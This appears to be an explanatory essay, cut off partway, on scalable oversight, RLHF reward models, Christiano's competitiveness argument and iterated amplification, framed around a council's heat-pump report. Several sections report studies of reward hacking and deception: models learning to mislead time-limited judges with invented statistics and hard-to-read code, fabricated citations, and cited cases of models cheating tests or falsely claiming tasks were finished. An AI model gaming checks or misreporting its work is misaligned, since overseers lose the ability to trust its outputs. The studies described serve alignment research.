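# Scalable oversight methods designed to be competitive: safety work, capabilities work, or both

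## Why training needs a judge, and what happens when the task is too hard to judge

Scalable oversight is a field of AI research that studies how a weaker judge can supervise an AI system on tasks the judge could not evaluate alone. The judge may be a person, a panel of experts or a less capable AI model, and supervision mostly means giving feedback during training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasize that people can provide only a limited amount of oversight when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasize that the system may be better than its human supervisors at most of what the task requires.

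Concern about safety drove the best-known proposals, which aimed to keep AI systems doing what people intend when people can no longer check the results themselves. The proposals also aimed for competitiveness, meaning that an aligned system should cost little more than the best system built without regard to alignment and perform about as well. A method that meets both aims may also be a better way to train powerful systems. The way a model learns explains why safety and capability would go together.

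### Labels, demonstrations and rewards

To make a language model, developers first train a large neural network to predict text, using books, code and web pages, until it can continue almost any passage. They call the result the base model and any later training post-training. Suppose the aim of post-training is a model that writes long research reports. If a city council asks whether to replace the gas boilers in its schools with heat pumps, the model searches the web, reads a few dozen documents and returns several thousand words with citations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer such systems, under the name "deep research" or something similar.

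The model needs a training signal, which can be labels, demonstrations or rewards. A label gives the right answer for an example, such as whether a document is relevant to the question. A demonstration is a report written by someone who knows how to write one, and training makes the model more likely to produce each word of it given the words before. A reward is a numerical score for a report that the model wrote itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many reports, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely.

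Training on demonstrations limits how well a model can perform. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the demonstrator must already know how to do the task nearly as well as possible, and that imitating such a person does not typically lead to performance far above the human level. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the limit depends on the source of the demonstrations, so examples from a search procedure or a stronger model can take a learner further than human examples would. Still, a person or a system has to produce a good report first. Training with rewards requires less of the teacher, who only has to recognize a good report. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than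 producing it.

Recognizing good work also takes expert time, and reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than experts have hours to make. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes this problem in document search for financial services. The usual workaround is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how a judge would rate an output, so that its predictions can replace the judge's ratings as rewards. When the reward model learns from people's ratings, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

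Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break RLHF into three steps. People look at samples from the model, for instance two heat-pump reports side by side, and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model *r* to those choices, commonly so that the gap between two scores gives the probability of a preference:

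P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If report A scores one point higher than the other report, the reward model predicts that a person would choose A about 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the report writer to score well on *r*, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. People never see most of the reports that shape the final model.

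### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

For some tasks, a few lines of code can replace all this. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) collects examples. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, and a program is quick to grade with a good set of tests, even if it would be tedious to read. But fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes five seconds to propose but would take years to test for benefits. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, when checks are fast, can be run in bulk and track quality closely, and when solutions can differ in quality by degrees.

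A hard-to-verify task, such as giving advice, planning strategy or doing research, is one with no easy, reliable automatic check of whether an output is good. Developers already combine these tasks with easily verified ones in a single training run. The pipeline in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) grades many mathematical answers by exact match and programs by running them against test cases, but it uses a learned preference model for search tasks.

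Training can do without an automatic check when people judge the task well. For example, everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it so. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and where human judgment is also systematically flawed. These are the tasks that call for scalable oversight. An automatic check doesn't guarantee much either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that a model can exploit a programmatic score on web search as readily as any other proxy, "because the check isn't the goal". A script can confirm that every footnote in the heat-pump report leads to a real page, but this doesn't establish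 that the page supports the sentence.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current AI models judge such reports. It groups 866 reports into pairs, triplets and quadruplets on the same question, with fairly close scores and similar lengths, so that a judge can't do well by preferring the longer text. The best conventional reward model picked the better report of a pair 68% of the time, against 50% for chance. General-purpose language models did much better as judges. GPT-4.1 reached 92% on pairs, but it put four reports in the right order only a third of the time, and the top score on that task was 61%. Most of the judges were models from 2025, so newer ones may well improve on these figures. A bigger limitation is that the answer key came from other AI judges, which used detailed scoring guides for each question. People with or studying for doctorates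 then removed the cases where they flatly disagreed. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a judge without a guide agrees with a judge that has one, rather than whether the reports are true.

### What a reward for looking good teaches

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. Because the viewers could not tell this from a real grasp, the reward based on their feedback did not distinguish the two either.

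*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a biography-writing test in which the reward combined several components, including detail and correctness. Training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to pack its sentences with exact dates, award years and invented examples. The total reward looked high, so a developer who watched only the total would have thought the training had succeeded.

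Fake citations show how hard it can be to tell what has gone wrong. A made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a judge who does not look it up. The model may not know the literature, or training may have rewarded the appearance of sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these explanations with 900 questions, some with well-known sources, some with real but obscure ones, and some with no correct source. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in the base models. A toy preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, favored the post-trained output 86% of the time because it contained more citations. But the rise in fabrication was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and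 instruction-following could explain the other results. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because nobody varied the reward during training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks whose right answers they could look up, and hired people to judge the outputs under time limits. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and judges had three minutes. In the other, it wrote programs, and judges had ten minutes. For the passages, the training reward came from reward models trained on human ratings. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests in the set, because a pilot study had found that judges typically wrote two or three simple tests.

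After this training, human approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the passages and by 14 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Judges became easier to fool. They accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. On the passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The trained model invented more convincing statistics than the untrained model did. It also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read, so judges fell back on simple tests that those programs could pass.

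Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. This time the models answered more accurately and misled people far less often. The starting models and training procedure were the same, so the models could have learned to do this the first time, but the flawed reward had made them more persuasive instead.

The lack of a trustworthy judgment of hard outputs thus caused the model both to learn the wrong goal and to fail to learn the skill. A safety researcher sees a system that deceives its overseers, while an engineer with no interest in safety sees wasted compute. Measuring only approval would have hidden both problems, because approval rose much less for the model that learned from true answers than for the one that learned to persuade.

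The models in that experiment were small and are now old, and the judges had little time. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Newer models show related behavior. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues collect, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Those cheats are fairly easy to catch, but wrong research reports often are not, and they tend to look complete. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated versions of real laboratories, sorted 126 of their reports against the hidden truth: 43 were correct, 69 were "plausible but wrong" (finished, but with something central wrong), 6 were incomplete and 8 were missing. The sample deliberately over-represents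 failing runs, so these counts don't give an overall error rate, but about five in six of the failures were finished reports.

### Repairing the judgment

Bowkis and colleagues see two options when human approval no longer indicates correctness. Developers can train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or they can improve the training signal on the hard task itself, which is what scalable oversight tries to do. For the council's report, that might mean splitting the report into claims small enough for a person to check against their sources, or having a second model argue that the cost estimate is wrong while the first defends it. It is still unclear whether the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and whether judgments of the pieces can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can combine many uncertain findings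 that share the same hidden assumptions.

If such a method worked, it would supply the judgment that was missing in Wen's first experiment. This would both stop a model from misleading people and make its answers better, and it is hard to see how anyone could get the first effect without the second.

### Where alignment ends and capability begins

Capability is what a system can do. Alignment concerns whether it does what people want, but researchers use the term differently. Leike and colleagues define a solution to the alignment problem by the system's behavior, which must accord with the user's intentions. The council intended to get a correct report, so a wrong one counts against alignment whatever the cause, and Leike and colleagues accept that a more competent agent may be better aligned for that reason. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, Paul Christiano,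 a researcher behind several of the methods that follow, distinguished an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" from one that is "competent or intelligent". On that view, an honest mistake about heat pumps is a failure of capability, and only the invented savings table raises a question of alignment. Naboulsi's study suggests how difficult it can be to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

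Elicitation sits on the border. The word means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. Li and Liu show why much of post-training may amount to this. When training maximizes reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the best attainable model writes report *y* with probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Say the base model writes careful reports a hundred times less often than slick ones. Careful reports overtake slick ones once their advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Nothing new has entered the model. With a judge who prefers the slick ones, the same arithmetic buries the careful reports deeper.

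The case is different when the base model would practically never write a given report. Li and Liu describe training that brings such outputs within reach as creating a capability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches new capabilities or only amplifies existing ones depends on the state of the base model. In Qu's experiments with three small models, mastery of the component skills did not guarantee that training would combine them, so a good judge is sometimes not enough.

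Elicitation is also partly about honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2021 hypothesis from Christiano and colleagues that a model may internally track what is true while its outputs fit what the evaluator can observe. If the model writing a report in some sense registers that a savings figure is shaky but includes it anyway, getting it to state that doubt makes the model more truthful and the report more useful, so the same change can be described as safety work or capabilities work.

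The last term is the alignment tax, the performance lost or extra resources spent in making a system aligned. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* covers worse performance, the expense of the alignment work and the delay before release. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the performance part as the score on a general test before safety training minus the score after it. A drop from 80 to 77 is a tax of 3, and a rise from 80 to 82 is a tax of −2. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reports both positive and negative taxes from earlier work, in which RLHF reduced the performance of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved larger models' scores on tasks presented without worked examples.

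*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its alignment tax is low. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the best case, "No Tax", in which aligning a system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Scalable oversight could go further on hard-to-verify tasks by making the aligned system perform better. If no other signal can train a model to write a sound report on heat pumps, then the aligned version is also the only good version, and companies will want the method whether or not they worry about safety. If one method repairs both the wrong goal and the missing skill, it raises the question of whether the research is safety work, capabilities work, or both.

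## 2016 and 2017: competitiveness becomes a requirement for alignment methods

The demand that safety methods keep pace with ordinary training owes much to Paul Christiano's blog posts. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017) collected arguments from earlier posts, some from 2016, into three requirements: a method for aligning AI should be secure, competitive and scalable.

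A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's surroundings. Christiano doesn't expect the system to perform well on every hostile input, but he hopes that none will make it actively try to hurt people.

A scalable method works just as well when the learning it relies on becomes much more powerful. Hand-written rewards probably aren't scalable in this sense. Suppose developers score the heat-pump report on its number of sources and whether it includes a savings table. A weak model might improve under that score, but a strong one would learn to fill the table with whatever scores best. Developers would have to fix the score each time the model improved, and Christiano warns that such continuing investment can make a method uncompetitive.

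Competitiveness concerns how much developers must sacrifice to make an AI system safe. Christiano notes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how large the sacrifice has to be. Ideally, it would be almost nothing. An alignment method should need no extra engineering for each new subject and little extra data or computation, and it should let developers use whatever techniques work.

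### An overhead that shrinks toward zero

Christiano gives a more precise test, under which a method succeeds if the fraction of resources spent on alignment, including research and running costs, converges to zero as AI systems become more powerful. Let C be what a system would cost without alignment and A the extra cost of aligning it. The fraction is A / (A + C), which goes to zero only if A grows more slowly than C. Christiano calls such costs "sublinear".

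In the invented figures below, the passing method's extra cost rises tenfold each time the system's cost rises a hundredfold, while the failing method's extra cost is always a tenth of the system's cost.

| Cost without alignment | Extra cost, passing method | Extra cost, failing method |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 (10%) | $100,000 (10%) |
| $100 million | $1 million (1%) | $10 million (10%) |
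| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $1 billion (10%) |

The two methods cost the same on the smallest system, so an experiment at that size would not show a difference between them. The test also depends only on the trend in the extra cost, not its level. A method that permanently adds 1% to the cost fails, although few companies would mind paying it, while a method that triples the cost of today's systems could pass if the extra cost grew slowly enough afterward.

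When a method relies on human judgment, the expert time it needs can grow in step with the system. If an expert has to read every tenth report that a model writes in training, a thousand times more reports means a thousand times more reading, and even more if better models write reports that take longer to check. Such a method can meet the competitiveness requirement only by getting more and more training out of each hour of expert time, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want.

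### Why ask for so much

Christiano's first reason is that researchers easily fool themselves. They can tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, they can't tell how far behind it will fall. A method that forbids some technique clearly gives something up, but how much depends on how important the technique becomes, which nobody knows in advance. Christiano thinks people facing that uncertainty tend to conclude that things will probably be fine. He adds that a method compatible with every technique people can foresee is more likely to work with the ones they can't.

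The other reason is coordination. If aligned AI is less efficient, by default the most efficient systems will belong to whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to accept the loss of efficiency, but Christiano expects such rules to be troublesome within one country and worse between countries, since a country that held back its AI industry could lose to a less careful rival. He writes that society will be able and willing to give up some efficiency, but the more it has to give up, the harder it is to get everyone to do so.

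In a later interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Christiano went further and said that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He then softened this, saying that without any rivalry people would still want nicer things next year, and the problem might be a third as large. He saw two ways out. Developers could all agree to build AI that does what people want, or researchers could make enough technical progress that safety and effectiveness no longer conflict. He thought that people's behavior would affect the outcome more than research done in advance, but that 10% more research would take very little, while a similarly large change in behavior would be an "epic project".

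The coordination argument supports keeping a method's overhead low, but not necessarily close to zero. If every large developer would accept a 5% overhead, a method with that overhead would be good enough. The stricter target is justified because it is hard to know beforehand that the overhead will stay at 5%. Other safety researchers put less weight on the requirement. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, cares less than Christiano does about aligned AI being competitive.

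The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished the post in January 2019. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented under it that the three requirements seem very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano, who had partly anticipated this objection, saw no fundamental obstruction yet. He wanted to understand any that existed, because doing so would show researchers which weaker goal to pursue and help institutions prepare for imperfect methods.

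Shah doubted that anyone would find the obstruction. Researchers might spend years trying to make systems robust in a way they could be sure of, without succeeding or learning why they had failed. Meanwhile, the systems people built in practice might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case most of the work would have been useless. Shah held this view tentatively, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had mattered a great deal.

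Shah's point about necessity seems right for competitiveness in particular, because Christiano himself expects society to tolerate some inefficiency. But relaxing the requirement would not make the methods less useful to people who want more powerful AI, since a method that uses more resources can still teach a model something that methods using fewer resources can't.

### From a competitive method to a new capability

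Christiano wrote the post as a case for alignment research. Put side by side, its claims also suggest a conclusion about capabilities:

1. An alignment method must match the best training available.
2. It must work on tasks where people cannot judge the results.
3. No other good training signal exists for those tasks.
4. So a method that succeeds can train systems that nobody could train before.

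Christiano's example is city planning. Developers could train a model to produce plans that sound good to people, which would give it roughly human-level judgment. To train superhuman judgment, they would have to spend billions of dollars trying out the model's ideas and telling it which ones worked, and Christiano sees no clear alternative. He doesn't want to stop at the human level, because that would give up huge amounts of value and the restraint would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to it. One of his proposed ways past the human level is amplification, which uses groups of people or AI systems as the teacher in place of a single person.

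At least one reader took competitiveness to imply an ambition to build powerful AI. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, a forum discussion from February 2019, a participant who had just read Christiano's argument wrote that the apparent goal of Christiano and his employer, OpenAI, was to create artificial general intelligence, align it and "make sure it's competitive enough to become widespread". Another participant agreed but wasn't sure that Christiano's view represented OpenAI's. However, this summary is mainly about which system spreads, and a system can spread without being able to do anything new.

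### Parity and advance

An alignment method can be competitive without advancing capabilities, because it only has to match the best available training. Suppose developers can already train a model to fix 80% of the bugs in a collection of programs by rewarding it for passing tests. An aligned model that also fixes 80% is competitive because it has reached parity with the existing model. An advance would be an ability that no other available method could train.

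An advance has to come from removing the supervision bottleneck by supplying a training signal where none existed. Competitiveness then hardly constrains the method, because it has no rival to match. If nothing else can train a good city planner, a method that trains one at ten times the usual cost still creates a new ability, though the cost will affect how many companies use it. The first premise on the list therefore does little to support the conclusion, which depends on the claims that people can't judge the work and that no other method can train a system to do it.

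It may be possible to train an AI in a skill even when no one is competent to judge its reasoning. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can refuse the design, or they can approve it and see whether the consequences are good. If they always refuse what they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. Approving the design gives them a training signal, since they may still be able to tell whether the accelerator works.

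Real outcomes are often a poor substitute because they take too long. A council that replaces its school boilers this year will not know the full cost for perhaps fifteen years, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts. Developers could use records from schools that switched long ago to train a model to predict the cost of options already tried, but these records would help less with a heating system that nobody has installed. The training signal is therefore weakest for new ideas, which are much of what people would want from a superhuman adviser.

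Crude proxies are much faster. Christiano wrote in 2017 that people could already state an objective for an AI agent that runs a company to maximize profit, although they could train only very weak agents to pursue it. Keeping law and order, or helping people understand their own values, is far harder to turn into a precise objective. In the interview, he said it is also easy to train an AI to increase visits to a website or presses of a button for indicating that the AI did well.

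A system trained on such a proxy may learn the desired skill in the process. Suppose a property company trains an agent to maximize its profit. The agent learns how people move around a city, which streets flood and what makes a neighborhood pleasant, and it uses this knowledge to raise rents. Now suppose an alignment method produces an equally skilled agent that plans for the residents. The residents are much better off, although nobody has gained an ability that the company lacked. The method therefore adds safety without adding capability, and it only has to match the first agent's skill to do so.

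But training on a proxy can also teach the wrong skill. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for human approval, and the models learned to persuade. If an agent rewarded for profit learns mainly to lobby the planning committee, then a method that rewards sound plans would have to teach it planning more or less from scratch, which would be an advance.

Bowkis and colleagues contrast improving the signal on a hard task with the possibility that skills carry over from easier ones. A model that learns to reason well about questions with known answers may reason just as well about questions without them. Supplying the missing signal might then do little to improve the model's ability, though developers could still need it to make the model report its reasoning honestly.

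The conclusion therefore depends on the task. It holds where outcomes are too slow or expensive to use, training on proxies teaches a different skill, and practice on easier tasks doesn't transfer. It can also stop being true, because a method that was the only way to train some skill in 2017 would offer only parity once someone had found another way.

Better results on the task don't show which case applies, because the residents would see the plans go from bad to excellent whether the old agent already understood cities or the new method had taught it. Telling the cases apart requires establishing whether the old agent could have produced the excellent plans with a different objective. This is again the problem of separating elicitation from new capability, and here the answer determines whether a piece of safety research has also made AI more powerful.

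### Differential progress as a test for funding

In August 2017, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) announced about $120,000 for independent researchers that year, enough to fund one person's work for a year at $10,000 a month. Christiano wanted to fund differential progress, which he defined as progress "which advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". His list of promising topics included amplification, which he described as a way to use several "pretty good, pretty smart" AIs to build a better and smarter one. It also included informed oversight, or training an AI both to act and to provide information that helps an overseer evaluate its actions. So Christiano evidently thought that work on making AI smarter could advance alignment more than AI in general.

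A method that achieves only parity easily meets Christiano's criterion, because it adds almost no capability. A method that removes the supervision bottleneck is harder to judge. It makes AI better at tasks that nobody could train it for by making AI do what people want on those tasks. The criterion requires the alignment benefit to be larger than the capability gain, but there is no common unit for comparing them.

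One argument for funding such a method anyway is that it would improve AI at tasks developers are less able to train it for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano worried that the world would keep getting better at making profits and attracting clicks without getting better at making good policies or working out what people want. A training signal for policy advice would increase capability, but it would also narrow that gap. However, a good signal is unlikely to be useful only for policy advice. A method that can judge a long report on school heating can probably also judge a marketing strategy or a plan for AI research.

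Two other topics on the list show that research can serve competitiveness without clearly serving differential progress, and vice versa. One is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where Christiano asks how few reward labels developers can get away with. Labels are part of the overhead that a method must reduce to be competitive, so this research is needed for alignment, but it would also help every company that pays for labels. The other topic is finding precise arguments for why particular alignment approaches won't work. These would help safety researchers decide which approaches to drop and would be of little use to anyone building a product. The more competitive an alignment method has to be, the more of the work goes into making training cheaper and more effective, and the less clear it is that this work advances alignment more than AI in general.

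The criterion is also relative, so a project can pass it and still do harm. Suppose a project brings alignment forward by three months and AI overall by two. It passes, but if the earlier AI creates problems that take four months of alignment research to solve, people end up less prepared than they were. How much this matters depends on how bad it is to speed up AI at all. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), a record of an earlier conversation, gives his view at the time that faster progress might leave society less ready for advanced AI, but that other considerations offset this risk. Someone who holds this view can accept more capability as a side effect than someone who thinks every month of delay is precious.

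In practice the criterion depended on Christiano's judgment. He would fund whatever he believed most helpful for alignment, and he was accountable to nobody else for those decisions. He also offered to look at finished work and say what he would have paid for it in hindsight. He could lower that amount to account for the harm from faster AI progress, but he gave no method for estimating that harm.

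Christiano also favored neglected topics, and in the February post he described research on deliberation and amplification as "almost completely empty". A grant for a neglected topic is more likely to produce work that would not otherwise happen. If companies neglect the topic because they have no use for it, the grant mostly advances safety, but if they haven't yet noticed that they could use it to train better systems, the grant may also lead them to notice sooner.

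## 2017 and 2018: iterated amplification builds a training signal where none exists

Christiano proposed getting past the human level by replacing the single human teacher with a group. In 2017 and 2018 he developed this into iterated amplification, a training procedure for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge. A person who can't answer a hard question alone may be able to with help from several copies of an AI model. The model then learns to give the group's answer by itself. This makes it a better helper, so the person can use copies of the improved model to answer a harder question.

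Christiano calls the step in which the group outdoes the single model "capability amplification." Researchers usually call the learning step "distillation." According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the procedure rests on two assumptions: a person can break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, and can do very small pieces unaided. It does not require anyone to be able to judge the finished work.

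### One question, two rounds

Suppose the council has twenty schools and wants to know which to convert to heat pumps first. The model starts out answering at random, so at first it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone, such as how much gas a school burned according to its bills. It learns to copy these simple answers.

In the first round, the person works on the bigger question of whether a heat pump would be cheaper to run than the gas boiler at one particular school. They ask copies of the model smaller questions and get these (invented) answers. The school burned 200,000 kilowatt-hours of gas last year, and 90% of that, or 180,000, became heat. A heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the school would need 60,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Gas costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and electricity costs 20 cents. The person combines these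 answers and concludes that the heat pump would cost $12,000 a year to run, compared with $14,000 for the boiler. After the person has answered many such questions about many schools, the model trains on the questions and final answers, but not the working, until a single copy can give the $2,000 saving directly.

In the second round, the person returns to the council's question. They ask the improved model how much each of the twenty schools would save, which now takes one query per school, and also what each conversion would cost and how old each boiler is. Then they rank the schools. They might start with the quickest payback, or with the boilers closest to failing, because a school without heat has to close. That choice can't be worked out from the gas bills, so the model has to learn it from how the person combines the answers. In this way it learns what the council cares about while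 it learns to plan. Once it can rank schools itself, a ranking can serve as one small answer within a question about the council's whole budget.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses H for the human, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of the model. Training teaches X to predict the output of Amplify^H(X). As X improves, so does Amplify^H(X), so the training target keeps changing. To save the human's time, another model, H′, learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers, and X then trains on the output of H′ working with copies of X. In practice, these processes run in parallel instead of in separate rounds.

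X can learn even from an inefficient group, such as ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The gains can also compound quickly. If every question splits into five, an answer learned after ten rounds takes the place of answering nearly ten million of the smallest questions, though the finished model gives it in a single step and may reach it in a completely different way.

### The same loop in AlphaGo Zero

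AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, learned in much the same way. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The program uses these estimates to guide 1,600 steps of tree search through possible moves and replies, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trains to predict the move the search chose, so the next search starts from better guesses. In his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called the program a proof of concept for his alignment strategy, with tree search as the amplification step.

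In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) reports that the loop started with a randomly weighted network and ran for 4.9 million games, with 25,000 games between updates. After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Ord also notes that Christiano, DeepMind and a third group arrived at the loop independently. Christiano's work therefore deserves little of the credit or blame for the loop.

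Christiano's iterated amplification trains a model much as AlphaGo Zero was trained, but without a score. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and the search looks for moves that lead to a win. Christiano and colleagues describe the lack of any such external objective as the key difference between their method and AlphaGo Zero's. In iterated amplification, the goal is defined only by how the human splits questions and combines answers.

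This lets the method work on questions like the council's but also removes a safeguard. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both players move at random, so the program always gets some information from outside itself. Copies of a model that share a mistaken belief about heat pumps can keep confirming it to one another. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments that followed.

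### Why thinking longer might preserve alignment

Christiano saw in AlphaGo Zero a way to train powerful systems without first finding a reward that tracks what people care about. Tree search turns a player into a slightly better one, and training repeats this until the player stops improving. If researchers could improve a system without changing its aims, repeating that step would produce a system that was very powerful and still aligned.

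Christiano did not think tree search would do this outside Go. If the goal is a simple one, such as the highest approval score for a heat-pump report, then searching harder turns up more reports that score well for bad reasons. Thinking longer does not optimize for a fixed target that could be exploited in this way. Given another week, an analyst who wants to help the council might recheck the cost estimate and also realize that nobody has asked the teachers about noise. The extra week would make the analyst both more capable and better at serving the council. Christiano hoped that thinking longer would likewise improve both the capability and the alignment of an AI system that already "wants", in some sense, to be aligned.

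A lot depends on that starting point, since an analyst who secretly favored the boiler supplier would also make good use of the week. The argument also covers only amplification. The model still has to learn from the group's answers, and another reader thought making this step safe was the approach's hardest challenge. A model could match the group on every training question and still behave differently on a new one.

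### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. A short program replaced the human and split the questions. The model saw a correct answer to a whole question only if the program could work it out alone.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* moves? | Make half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
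| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables first | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step and ask again from there | 24,000 |
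| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Permutation powering shows most clearly how the signal builds up. A list gives the next position for each of 64 positions. Looking up one move always returns the right answer, so the program can handle two or three moves without the model's help. Once the model has learned three-move questions, the program can split a seven-move question into two three-move questions and one lookup. Repeating this process extends the model to 15, 31 and 63 moves, which covers every question in the task.

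Errors build up in the same way. A 63-move question depends on sixteen three-move answers. If each were right 99% of the time and the model copied its teachers perfectly from then on, it would get about 85% of the 63-move questions right. Christiano and colleagues observed a slight loss of accuracy from one level to the next, but accuracy on the shortest questions quickly approached 100%, and the model learned all five tasks.

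They compared this with supervised learning, in which the model trains directly on correct answers. Amplification was at worst modestly slower. It also took about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer meant calling X and H′ between three and ten times each. But supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine answers. If an expert had to supply either, amplification would need roughly a thousandth as many examples from the expert.

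The saving in expert time is encouraging for competitiveness, but one set of small experiments can't show whether the extra computation would become a smaller share of the total, as Christiano's 2017 test requires. The experiments also compared amplification with supervised learning that had all the correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks amplification is meant for. OpenAI's stated aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. Amplification matched it on tasks chosen so that the researchers could check the results.

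Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiments. They did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they did. They trained the model to copy answers, although they expected that in many important applications it would be trained against a reward function learned from the group. They also had a ready-made range of questions that included every smaller question the program would ask, but a developer working on school heating would have to construct that range. The single lookups were always correct, whereas a council's records may be wrong.

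The experiment also didn't test whether amplification preserves alignment. A shortest path involves no value judgments, and the program that split the questions had no intentions to pass on or lose. The researchers tested, on a small scale, whether a model can learn a skill its teacher could not perform efficiently. The result is evidence for the capability side of the proposal, but the safety side still depended on the argument about thinking longer.

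### Two stated motives

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a training signal on more tasks. One is that "it would enable ML systems to perform new tasks", which they think could have a big impact. The other is that specifying complex goals better "may be vital to building robustly beneficial AI systems". They again worry about proxies, because a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. OpenAI likewise wrote in its announcement that better training signals would be valuable "for both learning new tasks, and for AI safety".

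The new abilities are thus one of the researchers' goals. Their main example is designing a public transit system, where each data point about real outcomes takes ten years to collect. They hoped that amplification would eventually work on complex tasks "for which no other training strategy is available", where any method that succeeds is by definition an advance.

### Decomposition with language models

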